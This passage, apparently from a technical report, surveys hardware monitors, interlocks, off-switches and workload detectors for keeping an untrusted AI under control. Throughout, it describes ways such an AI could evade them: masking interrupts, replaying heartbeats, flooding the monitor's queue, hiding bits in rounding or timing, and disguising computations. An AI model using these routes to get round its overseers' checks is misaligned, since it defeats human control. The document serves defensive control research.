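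The simplest way for a monitor to signal the host is to send an interrupt, but an operating system can tell the processor to postpone ordinary interrupts, which is called *masking* them. It does this routinely while updating data that an interrupt routine might also use. An AI that controls the operating system could mask the monitor's interrupt indefinitely.

A *non-maskable* interrupt, which computers use for serious events such as memory errors, reaches the processor even when software has disabled other interrupts. The processor then looks up the address of a handling routine in a table, which the operating system fills in on an ordinary server. An AI that controls the operating system could therefore supply a routine that does nothing. x86 processors also have a system management interrupt, whose routine sits in memory that the firmware can lock against the operating system. This is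 safer, but it adds the firmware to the trusted computing base.

Unlike these interrupts, a stall does not need the host's processor to run the right code. On many on-chip buses, the sender raises one wire when it has data to send, and the receiver raises another when it can accept them. Data move only when both wires are up, so a monitor acting as the receiver can hold them back by keeping its wire down, whatever software the host is running. PCIe does the same with credits. The receiver tells the sender how much buffer space is free, and the sender may not send more than that. Engineers call this *back-pressure*.

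Back-pressure can hold up harmless traffic behind a request that is waiting for approval. PCIe reads also time out if they go unanswered for a set period, often tens of milliseconds, and the resulting error may crash the software. The worst case is a deadlock. Suppose the payment monitor keeps its list of suppliers in the host's main memory and reads it over the same bus that it is stalling. The monitor needs the list to answer, but the list can't arrive while the bus is stalled. This is another reason to give the monitor its own memory.

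Hardware can also stop a whole core. *Clock gating* cuts off the regular ticks that drive the core's circuits, so it freezes with its data intact and can resume almost at once. *Power gating* cuts the electricity, so the core loses its data unless something has saved it first. But stopping a core does not stop devices it has already given work to. Unless the monitor stops them as well, a GPU partway through a long job keeps running, and a network card keeps sending data from memory.

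A *watchdog timer* handles the case where the monitor itself stops sending signals. The timer counts down and, if it isn't reset before it reaches zero, restarts the machine or cuts its power. In ordinary computers, the host's own software resets the timer to show that it has not crashed. An AI on the host could do that too, so here only the monitor should be able to reset it. If the monitor's reset signal has to travel through the host, it needs a signature and a fresh random number, because the AI could otherwise record one signal and replay it. Guillotine's heartbeat is a watchdog of this type.

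A watchdog limits the damage but may not prevent it. If the timer allows one second without a signal and the host can send data freely during that second, a network card that carries 100 gigabytes a second could send 100 gigabytes before the machine stops. A stall on the card would block all of it. The two work best together, with the stall controlling each request and the watchdog shutting down a machine whose monitor has failed.

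### Letting the processor run ahead

*Decoupling Dynamic Information Flow Tracking with a dedicated coprocessor* (Kannan, Dalton and Kozyrakis, 2009) describes the best-documented example of checking alongside a processor, a small coprocessor that tracks data from untrusted sources through a program. Each 32-bit word in memory has a four-bit label, and one of these bits might mean "this came from the network". If the program adds a labelled number to an unlabelled one, the result gets the label. If the program then tries to use a labelled value as the address of its next instruction, the program is probably under attack.

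Earlier designs put these labels into the main processor, and engineers had to alter almost every part of it. The coprocessor leaves the main core nearly unchanged:

1. The core completes an instruction and puts a short record of it in a queue.
2. The coprocessor takes the record, looks up the labels of the data involved and works out the label of the result.
3. It checks the labels against its rules.
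4. Meanwhile, the core continues with other instructions. It stalls only if the queue is full.
5. When the program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system, the core waits until the coprocessor has checked everything up to that point.
6. If a check fails, the coprocessor interrupts the core and hands control to a trusted program, which can shut down the program under attack.

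The core may complete some instructions after the one that breaks a rule. These can damage the program's own memory, but the program cannot open a file or send a message without a system call, and the core waits for the check at each system call. A program that shares writable memory with the damaged one may have to stop too. The operating system makes no system calls, so to protect it, the core also waits whenever the operating system accesses a device.

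The researchers built a prototype with a simple processor running Linux. The coprocessor needed about 7 per cent more logic and slowed a standard set of programs by an average of 0.79 per cent. A program they wrote to overload the coprocessor ran 10 per cent slower without a queue and 3 per cent slower with a queue of six places.

The coprocessor also has to keep up over longer periods, because a queue can absorb only short bursts of instructions that arrive faster than they can be checked. When the main core ran 1.5 times as fast as the coprocessor, the slowdown was 3.8 per cent, and at twice the speed it was 11.7 per cent. In *Raft*, a later design for RISC-V processors, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) explained that a small coprocessor has a good chance of keeping pace because it handles only instructions that the main core has completed, whereas the main core also loses time on wrong guesses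 about which instructions come next.

The method is harder to use with several cores. One core might copy a labelled value to a second core, which reads the value before the coprocessor has updated its label, so dangerous data would look safe. The coprocessors therefore have to process the labels in the same order as the cores exchanged the data.

For an untrusted AI, the waiting points matter more than the labels. The labels are good at catching attacks on honest programs, but an AI that writes its own programs could copy information without its label, for example by testing each bit and writing a new 0 or 1 to match. The AI could not avoid a wait that the hardware imposes on every device access, provided the hardware recognises those accesses by itself, for example by their addresses. If a waiting point depends on the operating system's code, an AI in control of the operating system could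 remove it.

The low overhead also depends on a direct connection to the core. *A small and adaptive coprocessor for information flow tracking in ARM SoCs* (2018) used an existing Arm chip, and the program had to contain extra instructions to help the coprocessor follow it. The overhead in communication time was 335 per cent, compared with 1,280 per cent for an earlier method adapted to the same chip. The lowest published figure was 5.4 per cent, for a design that did not cover all flows of information. Chen, Arias and colleagues wrote in *FineDIFT* (2022) that earlier attempts to protect a program's data this way often had large overheads in hardware, software or both.

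### Programmable checkers

A coprocessor with fixed circuits can enforce only the kinds of rules its designers planned for. FlexCore, which Deng and colleagues presented in 2010, placed an FPGA fabric beside the core, which lets the owner reconfigure the fabric as a different checker. The core sends the fabric information about each instruction, and the fabric checks the instruction against the rule the owner has loaded.

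An FPGA takes time to rewire, and exchanging data with the core adds delay. *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (2026) describes checking only bus traffic as a common way to reduce this delay. The bus carries at most a tenth as many events as the core's registers, but rules that cover only the bus have to be coarser. The paper instead proposes a reprogrammable monitor made from the same standard circuits as an ordinary chip, so that it can sit next to the core and check every instruction at full speed. Its rules can include time limits, such as requiring an answer within a certain number of clock ticks after each request. The monitor's size and speed stay the same when the rule changes.

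FlexCore used a simple processor that handles instructions in order. Modern processors work on many instructions at once and may complete several per clock tick. In *FireGuard*, Jiang, Ainsworth and Jones (2025) built a checker for a modern processor that completes up to four instructions per tick. A filter selects the instructions relevant to the current rules and sends their data to a group of very small cores, which run the checks as ordinary programs.

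| Check | Slowdown with 4 small cores | Slowdown with 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Compare copies of return addresses (shadow stack) | 2.1% | Not given, but 0.4% with 6 |
| Catch accesses outside reserved memory | 39% | 6% |
| Catch use of memory that the program has released | 42% | 16% |

The heavier checks are slower because they examine every read and write of memory. Even with 12 small cores checking for accesses outside reserved memory, one video-encoding program still ran 58.9 per cent slower. The main core has to stall whenever the small cores or the filter fall too far behind. When Jiang and colleagues narrowed the filter from four instructions per tick to two, the filter alone added 16 per cent to the running time, and a one-instruction filter added 34 per cent.

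FireGuard detected most attacks within 200 nanoseconds, but the slowest detections took more than 2,000. The main core runs at 3.2 billion clock cycles a second, so in 2,000 nanoseconds it goes through 6,400 cycles and can complete thousands of instructions. FireGuard is therefore too slow to stop the offending instruction. But delaying each network message by a few microseconds would leave enough time for even these slow detections, and few users would notice the delay.

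Jiang and colleagues tested FireGuard on reconfigurable chips that imitated the finished processor. They estimated that one check would add less than 1 per cent to the area of three commercial chips, from Apple, Huawei and Intel. It added 25.9 per cent to the area of their own small research core. *FlexStep* (2025), which uses ordinary cores to check one another for hardware errors, needs 2.21 per cent more area and 2.89 per cent more power. These figures leave out the work a core cannot do while checking another.

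### The same checks on an accelerator

These experiments used general-purpose processors. An accelerator performs far more operations, so checking each one is much less practical. FireGuard's main core completed about 4 billion instructions a second, while an H100 performs roughly 500,000 times as many simple operations in the same time. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because one accelerator instruction can perform thousands of operations, but a monitor that checks the numbers themselves would still have to handle every operation.

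Making the accelerator wait once for each job is more practical. GuardAIn does this while it locks out the host and checks the list of operations. It adds very little overhead with large models, which suggests that a wait of this kind is acceptable.

The number of waits can matter more than their length. Suppose a model has 100 layers, is split across several GPUs, and takes 10 milliseconds to produce each token. A check of 100 microseconds per token at the machine's outer boundary would add 1 per cent. But the GPUs might exchange results twice per layer, or 200 times per token. A wait of 100 microseconds at every exchange would add 20 milliseconds, and the model would take three times as long. Checks at the outer boundary can therefore be fairly slow, but checks between GPUs have to be very fast.

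### Embedded off-switches

The checks described so far apply to individual requests or instructions. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposed that an accelerator should stop all work unless someone outside regularly renews its permission to run. As with flexHEG, which Petrie also worked on, the main adversary is a person or organisation with physical access to the chips, such as a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock more than 10,000 of them.

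The design scatters thousands of small security blocks through each chip. Each block controls a simple but necessary part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending packets of data left or right according to the first digit of their address. If one block stops working, nearby calculations go wrong. To use the chip, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits inside them.

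Every block keeps its own *usage allowance*, a number that starts at zero when the chip powers on. To raise it, the block needs a licence:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number, called a *nonce*.
2. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them out, probably through the chip's owner.
3. An outside authority decides whether the chip may continue. If so, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key.
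4. The controller passes each licence back to the right block.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into it.
6. If the licence is valid and matches the nonce, the block raises its allowance by a fixed amount.
7. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the circuits it controls.

The nonce prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The owner and the controller can interrupt the exchange, but they gain nothing, because the chip stops without new licences. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a stolen chip in a shielded room. The blocks also hold no secret, so an attacker who examines one under a microscope finds only a public key.

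A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Petrie estimates that sending out the nonces takes roughly 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes per nonce, that implies a chip with somewhat fewer than 1,000 blocks, and 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes. The licences that come back would add 64 kilobytes per 1,000 licences, assuming typical 64-byte signatures.

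These are small amounts, but Petrie acknowledges that they may worry operators of data centres with no outside connection. Random numbers look like encrypted data, so an operator cannot easily tell whether the outgoing 10 kilobytes contain anything else. Ten kilobytes could hold more than 300 256-bit secret keys.

The paper contains estimates but no prototype, and Petrie lists several other limits. Designing new chips takes years, and replacing the old ones takes longer. The leading manufacturers would have to cooperate, and thousands of extra blocks could complicate the chip's layout. Outsiders could trust the chips only after a detailed investigation of the design, the factory and the handling of the keys. An attacker might also find a way to run programs that use only circuits without a block, so somebody would have to check that every route through the chip has several blocks on it.

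The blocks' greatest limitation for forcing an AI to use a monitored unit is that they gate all work alike. A block that controls addition counts the additions in a fluid simulation the same way as those in the AI's own model. The AI needs a valid licence to run either, and the same licence covers both. Petrie suggests that future licences might cover only certain model weights or approved jobs, but does not explain how a block would recognise them.

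The blocks are also slow to act. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a network failure does not stop the chips. If an authority decides on Monday to shut down a dangerous model whose licence lasts until Wednesday, the model can run until then. The licence's allowance counts operations instead of hours, so a chip that is switched on but idle would keep it longer. Off-switches could stop an AI from running on stolen chips, or eventually force one to stop everywhere, but they could not hold back an individual payment.

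### How long requests wait

A monitor that holds individual requests while it checks them can become a bottleneck well before it reaches its limit. Suppose a check takes 50 microseconds on average, so the monitor can handle at most 20,000 requests a second. Even below that rate, requests may have to wait for one another because several can arrive together and some take longer to check.

Queueing theory has a simple formula for one monitor that takes requests in order, if the requests arrive at random and the checking times are also random (exponentially distributed). Let $\mu$ be the number of requests that the monitor can check per second and $\lambda$ the number that arrive. The average delay, including the check itself, is

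$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

At 10,000 requests a second, this gives $1/10{,}000$ of a second, or 100 microseconds. At 19,000, it gives $1/1{,}000$ of a second, or 1 millisecond.

| Requests a second | Share of time the monitor is busy | Average delay | Average number of requests waiting or being checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 100 microseconds | 1 |
| 16,000 | 80% | 250 microseconds | 4 |
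| 19,000 | 95% | 1 millisecond | 19 |
| 19,900 | 99.5% | 10 milliseconds | 199 |

Traffic nearly doubles between the first and third rows, but the delay grows tenfold. Some requests wait much longer than average. At 19,000 requests a second, one in a hundred takes more than 4.6 milliseconds. At 20,000 or more, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies.

If every check took exactly 50 microseconds, the average delay at 19,000 requests a second would fall from 1 millisecond to 525 microseconds. A second monitor working from the same queue would reduce it to about 65 microseconds, even if check times still varied. But the two monitors would have to share any information that a rule depends on, such as the total of the day's payments.

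### Flooding and throttling

An AI could take advantage of this by sending requests that it does not need. Suppose other programs send 10,000 genuine requests a second and the AI adds 9,000 pointless ones. The delay for every program rises from 100 microseconds to 1 millisecond. If the AI adds 11,000, the queue grows by 1,000 requests a second. After a minute, 60,000 requests are waiting, and a new request takes three seconds to get through.

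The AI might not need many requests to overload the monitor if it can find ones that are slow to check, such as payment orders with very long invoices. If these raised the average checking time to 100 microseconds, the monitor would reach its limit at 10,000 requests a second. A monitor should therefore cap the time it spends on each request and refuse any that exceed the cap.

*Throttling* limits how many requests each source can send. If the AI is capped at 5,000 requests a second and all other sources together at another 5,000, the total cannot exceed 10,000, and the average delay stays at 100 microseconds. The limit has to apply before requests enter the shared queue. Guillotine, for example, throttles the model's interrupts before they reach a hypervisor core. Separate queues for different sources are better still, because in a shared queue the AI could use the delays to send hidden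 signals to another program.

Stalling the sender also limits flooding. If each core on the host must wait for an answer before sending another request, a host with 64 cores can have at most 64 requests in the queue. At 50 microseconds each, the last one would wait about 3.2 milliseconds on average, and an AI that flooded the queue would mostly slow itself down.

A deliberate delay can make a check stronger. One version of Petrie's security block relies on a secret list of 10,000 bits, shared with the authority, instead of encryption. Each licence must include 50 of these bits, chosen at random. After about 100 licences, an attacker who recorded them all might know half the list and would have to guess about 25 bits to forge the next one, which would take about $2^{25}$, or 34 million, attempts. At a million attempts a second, this would take half a minute, but if the block accepts only one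 attempt a second, it would take about a year.

### Failing open or failing closed

Designers also have to decide what happens when the monitor crashes, loses power or takes too long. A system that *fails open* lets requests through unchecked, while one that *fails closed* blocks them until the monitor is working again.

Complete mediation requires every request to be checked, so the system must fail closed, blocking requests when the monitor stops working. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults is similar, in that a system refuses access unless something has expressly permitted it. Failing open would be especially dangerous with an untrusted AI, which could escape every rule at once by overloading or crashing the monitor. Mickens and colleagues designed Guillotine to fail closed.

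A system can fail open by accident. On many computers, a read from a PCIe device that has stopped responding returns all ones. If a gate reads the monitor's answer over PCIe and treats a one as approval, it will let everything through when the monitor stops responding. An approval should therefore be a signature or some other value that a broken part is very unlikely to produce.

If the system fails closed, the host stops whenever the monitor does. A monitor that is out of action for just 0.1 per cent of the time would stop the host for almost nine hours a year. Petrie's security blocks have a similar drawback, because using many blocks makes them hard to disable but also makes it more likely that one will fail. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in a year, about 1 per cent of chips would have a broken block each year, or 160 in a cluster of 16,000.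 Petrie expects ordinary design and testing methods to keep this risk low, as they do for a chip's many other components.

An operator who has lost several hours of work to a faulty monitor may also be tempted to install a bypass switch. The AI, or a person it has persuaded, could then cause faults until somebody used the switch. A spare monitor that applies the same rules is a safer way to handle frequent failures.

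The right choice may differ between requests on the same machine. The engineering company can fail closed on payments, because most suppliers can wait an hour for their money. If the monitor fails while a robot arm is holding a heavy load, the arm should stop moving, keep its brakes on and stay powered, and a simple controller outside the AI's reach should enforce this. Some systems, such as one that adjusts a patient's ventilator, have no safe way to stop. There, the AI's failure to act could be as harmful as a wrong action, so the designer needs a trusted backup that can take over before the monitor blocks anything.

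## Whether the unit can tell which computation it is given

A monitor that can make the host wait still has to decide whether to let the job through. It can check a payment order by comparing the payee and amount with a list. But a job for an accelerator arrives as a program and very large tables of numbers, and the monitor may have no way to tell what they are for.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates three tasks. *Compute accounting* measures how much work a chip has done. *Workload classification* sorts the work into broad kinds, such as training a model, running a finished one (*inference*) or doing something unrelated to AI. *Detailed workload verification* checks a particular property, such as whether the training data included material on weapons. A rule about fluid simulation would require finer categories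 than workload classification usually uses, because the monitor would have to distinguish one type of scientific calculation from many others.

### Why one matrix multiplication looks like another

Most of an accelerator's work on an AI model is matrix multiplication. Each layer of the model multiplies a table of weights $W$ by a table of incoming numbers $X$. The earlier formula for dye in a pipe can take the same form. If $r = c\,\Delta t/\Delta x$ and $u$ is the list of concentrations in all the cells, one time step is

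$$u^{\text{new}} = A\,u,$$

where $A$ has $1 - r$ along its diagonal, $r$ just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. (The cell where the dye enters needs a separate rule.) The accelerator handles $W$ and $A$ in the same way.

A monitor that could read $A$ might notice all the zeros. But the host can choose another matrix $P$ whose effect it knows how to undo, and work with the scrambled values $v = Pu$. The step then becomes

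$$v^{\text{new}} = (P A P^{-1})\,v,$$

which is the same simulation, usually without the pattern of zeros. At the end, the host multiplies by $P^{-1}$ to recover the concentrations. With 1,000 cells, a scrambled step takes about 2 million operations instead of 3,000. Even that is very little work for an accelerator, so the disguise costs the host time without making the calculation impossible.

Large training runs are difficult to monitor because no single chip's work reveals their purpose. Petrie and Aarne describe a developer who presents one long training run as several unrelated, consecutive runs, each of which would look acceptable alone. To catch this, a monitor has to find out that one run's result was the starting point of the next.

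### Logs, scanning, declarations and restricted interfaces

Petrie and Aarne consider four ways for flexHEG's guarantee processor to check a claim about an accelerator's work. The simplest is to keep records for a human auditor. The hardware stores a hash of the accelerator's memory at random moments. In an audit, the developer hands over the full memory snapshots that match the hashes, along with the code and data that explain how each snapshot led to the next. A developer who invents a false history has to make it fit snapshots taken at moments nobody could predict.

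These audits would take skilled engineers a lot of time and expose the developer's secrets. One compromise is to keep the logs on site and open them only after an incident, as with an aircraft's flight recorder.

*Automatic scanning* needs no human auditor and no changes to the developer's code. The guarantee processor infers the kind of work being done from clock cycles, power, memory use and communication between accelerators. It will sometimes flag permitted work and miss forbidden work. An adversary with a copy of the scanner can keep altering a forbidden job until it passes. Petrie and Aarne suggest rescanning old logs whenever the scanner improves, so that a cheat would have to fool future versions too. This might deter a company or state that fears exposure, but it is harder to rely on against an AI that may not care about being discovered later.

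Under *compute-graph declaration*, the developer states what the accelerators will do, and the guarantee processor checks the statement. A compute graph lists each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and shows where its inputs come from and where its result goes. The developer can declare the whole graph in advance, which lets the processor reject a job before it starts. This does not work if the data determines which operations run, as in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many parts. In that case, the developer declares each operation as it happens.

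A running declaration also avoids the limit set by Rice's theorem, because it records what the accelerator did instead of predicting what a program would do. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator runs 10 small programs a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would then produce a gigabyte of records every second, too much for each device to keep a full copy for long. They still recommend running declarations as the main goal of an ambitious research project, and estimate that the description language and checking system would take about 20 person-years.

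Even an accurate graph does not show what a computation is for. For the scrambled simulation, it would show repeated multiplication by a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. The monitor could check where that matrix came from. The weights of an approved model have a known fingerprint, which this matrix would not match.

The remaining approach makes more use of this idea by giving developers access to the accelerator only through a *restricted interface*. The interface might prevent developers from writing loops whose length depends on the data, or require them to state the size of the model. An operator who only wants to run a finished AI could offer a single function that runs one approved model on a given text. The unit would then only have to check the model's fingerprint.

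Restricting the interface prevents some forbidden jobs outright, so it leads to fewer mistakes than scanning. But developers have to fit their work to it. Adapting an existing framework such as PyTorch would save effort but might bring in weaknesses from code that wasn't written with security in mind. Like a host that runs only approved programs, a restricted interface also limits AI agents that write new software, because they need more than one fixed function.

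### Counting operations across many accelerators

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough guide to its abilities, and regulators have set thresholds based on it. Counting operations on one accelerator is fairly simple if its counters are reliable. It is harder in a cluster, where accelerators exchange results and the count has to include every operation that could have contributed to the final output.

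Petrie and Aarne's method gives each interlock a log with one entry for every accelerator whose work may have influenced its data:

1. Every accelerator is off for long enough to lose whatever was in its memory, then starts again.
2. Its interlock creates a new identity number for the session and sets its own count to zero.
3. As the accelerator works, the interlock adds to that count.
4. When the accelerator sends data, the interlock attaches its whole log.
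5. The receiving interlock adds any entries it did not have. Where both logs have an entry, it keeps the higher number.

If $L_i(s)$ is the count that interlock $i$ holds for accelerator $s$, then a message from $j$ changes it to

$$L_i(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(s),\, L_j(s)\big).$$

The total behind any piece of data is the sum of the entries in its log.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B. B performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. A's log now has 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a correct total of 3,000. If each interlock kept only a running total, A's would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting A's 2,000 operations twice.

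Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log for a million accelerators takes about 30 megabytes. That is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators exchange in training, but it would add a lot to a short message. Petrie and Aarne suggest that some devices could summarise the counts of whole groups.

A log can also become out of date while a long message is still going out, because the accelerator may do more work that affects the end of the message. The interlock can allow for this by adding a margin to the count at the start and stopping the message if the accelerator exceeds that margin.

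The most serious gap is data from outside the cluster. A developer could finish one training run, export the half-trained model and bring it back as ordinary "training data" with an operation count of zero. To prevent this, an auditor could inspect a sample of outside data and sign its hash, or all outside data could be held for a fixed period before use. If each run may use $10^{26}$ operations and imported data is held for three months, a model that needs $10^{27}$ operations would take ten runs with nine delays between them, or 27 months plus the running time.

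Like Petrie's off-switches, the count treats all operations alike, so it can limit the size of a training run but cannot pick out a private simulation.

### Recomputing a small sample

A declaration or a count is only as good as the evidence that the accelerator did what the host claims. One test is to repeat some of the work on the guarantee processor, which would have about $1/192$ of a Blackwell chip's speed. Suppose it recomputes each unit of work with probability $1/192$, and the host cannot predict which units it will choose. The chance that $k$ false units all escape is

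$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{192}\right)^k.$$

| False units | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 500 | 7% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% |

If each unit is one small program and the accelerator runs ten a second, a host that falsified every unit would produce 1,000 false results in 100 seconds. Random recomputation would therefore catch a long hidden training run almost at once, but it would very probably miss a single false result, which could be all an AI needs.

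Checking a matrix multiplication can take much less computation than repeating it. To check a claim that $C = AB$, *Freivalds' algorithm* picks a random list $x$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. An incorrect $C$ passes at most half the time. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, one test takes about 100 million operations, while the full multiplication takes 137 billion. A processor with $1/192$ of the accelerator's speed could test every multiplication seven times, and an incorrect result would pass all seven tests with a probability of at most $1/128$, or 0.8 per cent.

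The difficulty is getting the data to the checker fast enough. If each number takes one byte, the checker would have to read about 50 megabytes every 70 microseconds, or more than 700 gigabytes a second, to keep up with an H100 at full speed. An interlock beside the memory might be able to read data that fast, but one at the network card could not.

Neither test detects work that the host never declared. An accelerator could perform every declared operation correctly and run a simulation in the time left over. If the declared work takes up 80 per cent of an H100's capacity, the other 20 per cent provides about $4 \times 10^{14}$ simple operations a second. At that rate, the large simulation of $10^{18}$ operations in the earlier example would take about 42 minutes. Checkers therefore also have to account for idle time. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About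 AI Development* (2025) describes a register of each chip's activities, which a data centre could use to show that it had too few chip-hours left for a violation.

### Why honest results may differ

Recomputation is complicated by the fact that two machines correctly running the same computation often produce different bits. This happens because computers round numbers after each step, and the order of the steps affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 is lost in the rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the answer is 101.

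An accelerator splits long sums among thousands of circuits. The order in which it adds the numbers can depend on which circuit finishes first, how many requests the accelerator handles together, and how the operator has divided the model between chips. A different order can slightly change the result. In a language model, that tiny difference can change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens, and everything after that token may differ too.

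The checker could accept results that are close enough, but a dishonest host could then hide information in the permitted differences. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens contains 50 places where either of two tokens would pass. The host can encode one bit at each place, so it could send a 256-bit key in six answers. To prevent this, the operator can fix the order of the sums and record how many requests the accelerator handled together, so another machine can reproduce the result exactly. This may slow the accelerator, because the fastest order is not always the same.

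### Recording the traffic and recomputing elsewhere

Some researchers think building a trustworthy checker into the accelerator is misplaced effort. They would leave the AI chips untrusted, record the traffic on the cables outside them, and later check samples of it on separate hardware.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, argue that two rival states may never be able to trust the same complex chip. A supplier could have hidden a malicious circuit in the design, a factory could have altered the silicon in ways that are very hard to find, and nobody could repair either fault after installation. Their design instead uses *network taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. It works in five stages:

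1. Taps cover every cable between the data centre and the outside world.
2. A gateway computes hashes of the traffic and sends only these to the verifier, for example an inspector from a rival state. The operator stores the data itself.
3. Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The operator delivers the matching data to a secure facility, which does not show it to the verifier.
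5. The facility repeats the declared computation and checks that it produces the recorded output.

The gateway also rewrites the unused or freely chosen parts of each packet's header and changes the packet's timing, so the operator cannot hide messages there. The operator needs to know that the gateway sends only hashes. A passive optical splitter, which divides the light in a fibre without any computing, gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives.

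The approach needs no new AI chips, so an operator could add it to an existing data centre with 100,000 accelerators or more. Confidential data can stay on the operator's site if the checking facility is there too. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost roughly as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. Taps closer to the chips would show more, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that tapping an individual chip's links to memory or to other chips would be very difficult.

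Random sampling works well against large-scale cheating. If a fraction $p$ of the records is false and the verifier checks $k$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If 0.1 per cent of the records are false, a verifier that makes 3,200 checks has a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are. If only one record among a billion is false, the chance of finding it with the same number of checks is 0.0003 per cent.

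This design detects violations but does not prevent them. The gateway cleans up headers and timing but lets the messages themselves through, so a forbidden result can leave the data centre, and the verifier finds out later or not at all.

Repeating the computation can, however, show that an outgoing message did not depend on a private simulation. Schneider's analysis ruled out exact enforcement of a rule against such dependence by a monitor that watches only a single run. If the facility reproduces the message exactly from the declared model, programs and inputs, the declared work was enough to produce it, and a hidden simulation did not change it. To do this, the facility must exactly repeat everything the AI used, including its programming tools. It would also have to know where the inputs came from, because a hidden result could return to the model as part of a declared input.

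One objection is cost. Chat services often send each token in a separate package that adds about 200 bytes. At a million tokens a second, the operator would have to store 17 terabytes of packaging alone each day. The site also needs guards or cameras to make sure nobody adds an untapped cable or a radio. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted computing facility for repeated work "a tall order".

Another objection is that taps cover only registered hardware. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists smuggled chips, secret stockpiles and military data centres among the ways governments could lose track of AI hardware. He notes that most AI computing power is now in relatively few large data centres, which makes tracking easier. But a model that needs 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train may need only a few to run. A small unregistered cluster would be enough to run a stolen copy, or an AI that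 had copied itself. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside their design, and a guarantee processor would not solve it either, because it can check only the accelerator it is attached to.

### How well classifiers recognise work

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) measures how much a monitor can learn without reading the data. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, using nine counters that NVIDIA's GPUs already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and PCIe traffic. They then trained a classifier to distinguish training from everything else. The classifier works partly because training takes more energy. After a model produces an answer, training requires a second pass back through it, which takes about twice as many operations as the first.

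An AI that controls the host could falsify these counters or replay old readings unless the hardware protects them. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200 GPU (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, 2026). They found that training is easiest to recognise when it updates the model's weights, because the GPU then spends its time moving data and draws less current.

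Both teams trained their classifiers on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on permitted work, and it raised an alarm at anything else.

| Test | Signal | Overall result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in counters, once a second | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
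| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million readings a second | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current, about 200,000 readings a second | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second periods detected |

The disguise that was hardest for the first two classifiers to detect mixed ordinary inference with a light form of training that changes only a small set of added weights. Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for the brief dip in current when those weights change. Their four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, whether or not they evaded detection.

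Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98 per cent accurate, but it would still raise many false alarms in a large data centre because it wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the runs that were not training. If 10 of 10,000 jobs were hidden training, it would probably catch nearly all 10 and also flag about 306 honest jobs. An inspector could investigate those, but a monitor that automatically stopped every flagged job would cause a lot of disruption.

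Kimpson's detector had fewer false alarms and found all 188 hidden episodes in a day of recordings, typically within 3 seconds. But it depends on a record that includes all permitted work and nothing else. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the record, the detector raised an alarm almost continuously while the GPU was idle. Letting forbidden work into the record was more dangerous. Adding 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of hidden training completely, without causing extra false alarms that would have revealed the problem.

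The test used one GPU and a small model of 168 million parameters, and nobody tried to tailor a disguise to evade the detector. More detailed classification may also slow down the jobs being monitored. Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE, an earlier system that distinguishes families of AI models, was 87 to 93 per cent accurate, but its measurements made jobs take 13 to 54 times as long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as they grow more alike.

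### Recognising payments and simulations

The signing unit computes every signature for the engineering company's payments itself, so it does not have to recognise a signature among other calculations. It does need the details of each payment to check what it is signing. Many signing devices accept only the hash of a document, which does not reveal the payee or the amount. The company's unit should therefore receive the whole order, check it and compute the hash itself. Even then, it cannot detect a false invoice from an approved supplier.

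The fluid simulation is harder to recognise, and how much harder depends on what else the AI is allowed to do. If the accelerators are supposed to run only one approved model, a large simulation would probably change the current enough to stand out. A detector that reacted in 3 seconds and could cut the power would stop the earlier eight-minute simulation with less than 1 per cent of the work done. But Kimpson measured this reaction time for hidden training, so somebody would need to repeat the test with simulations.

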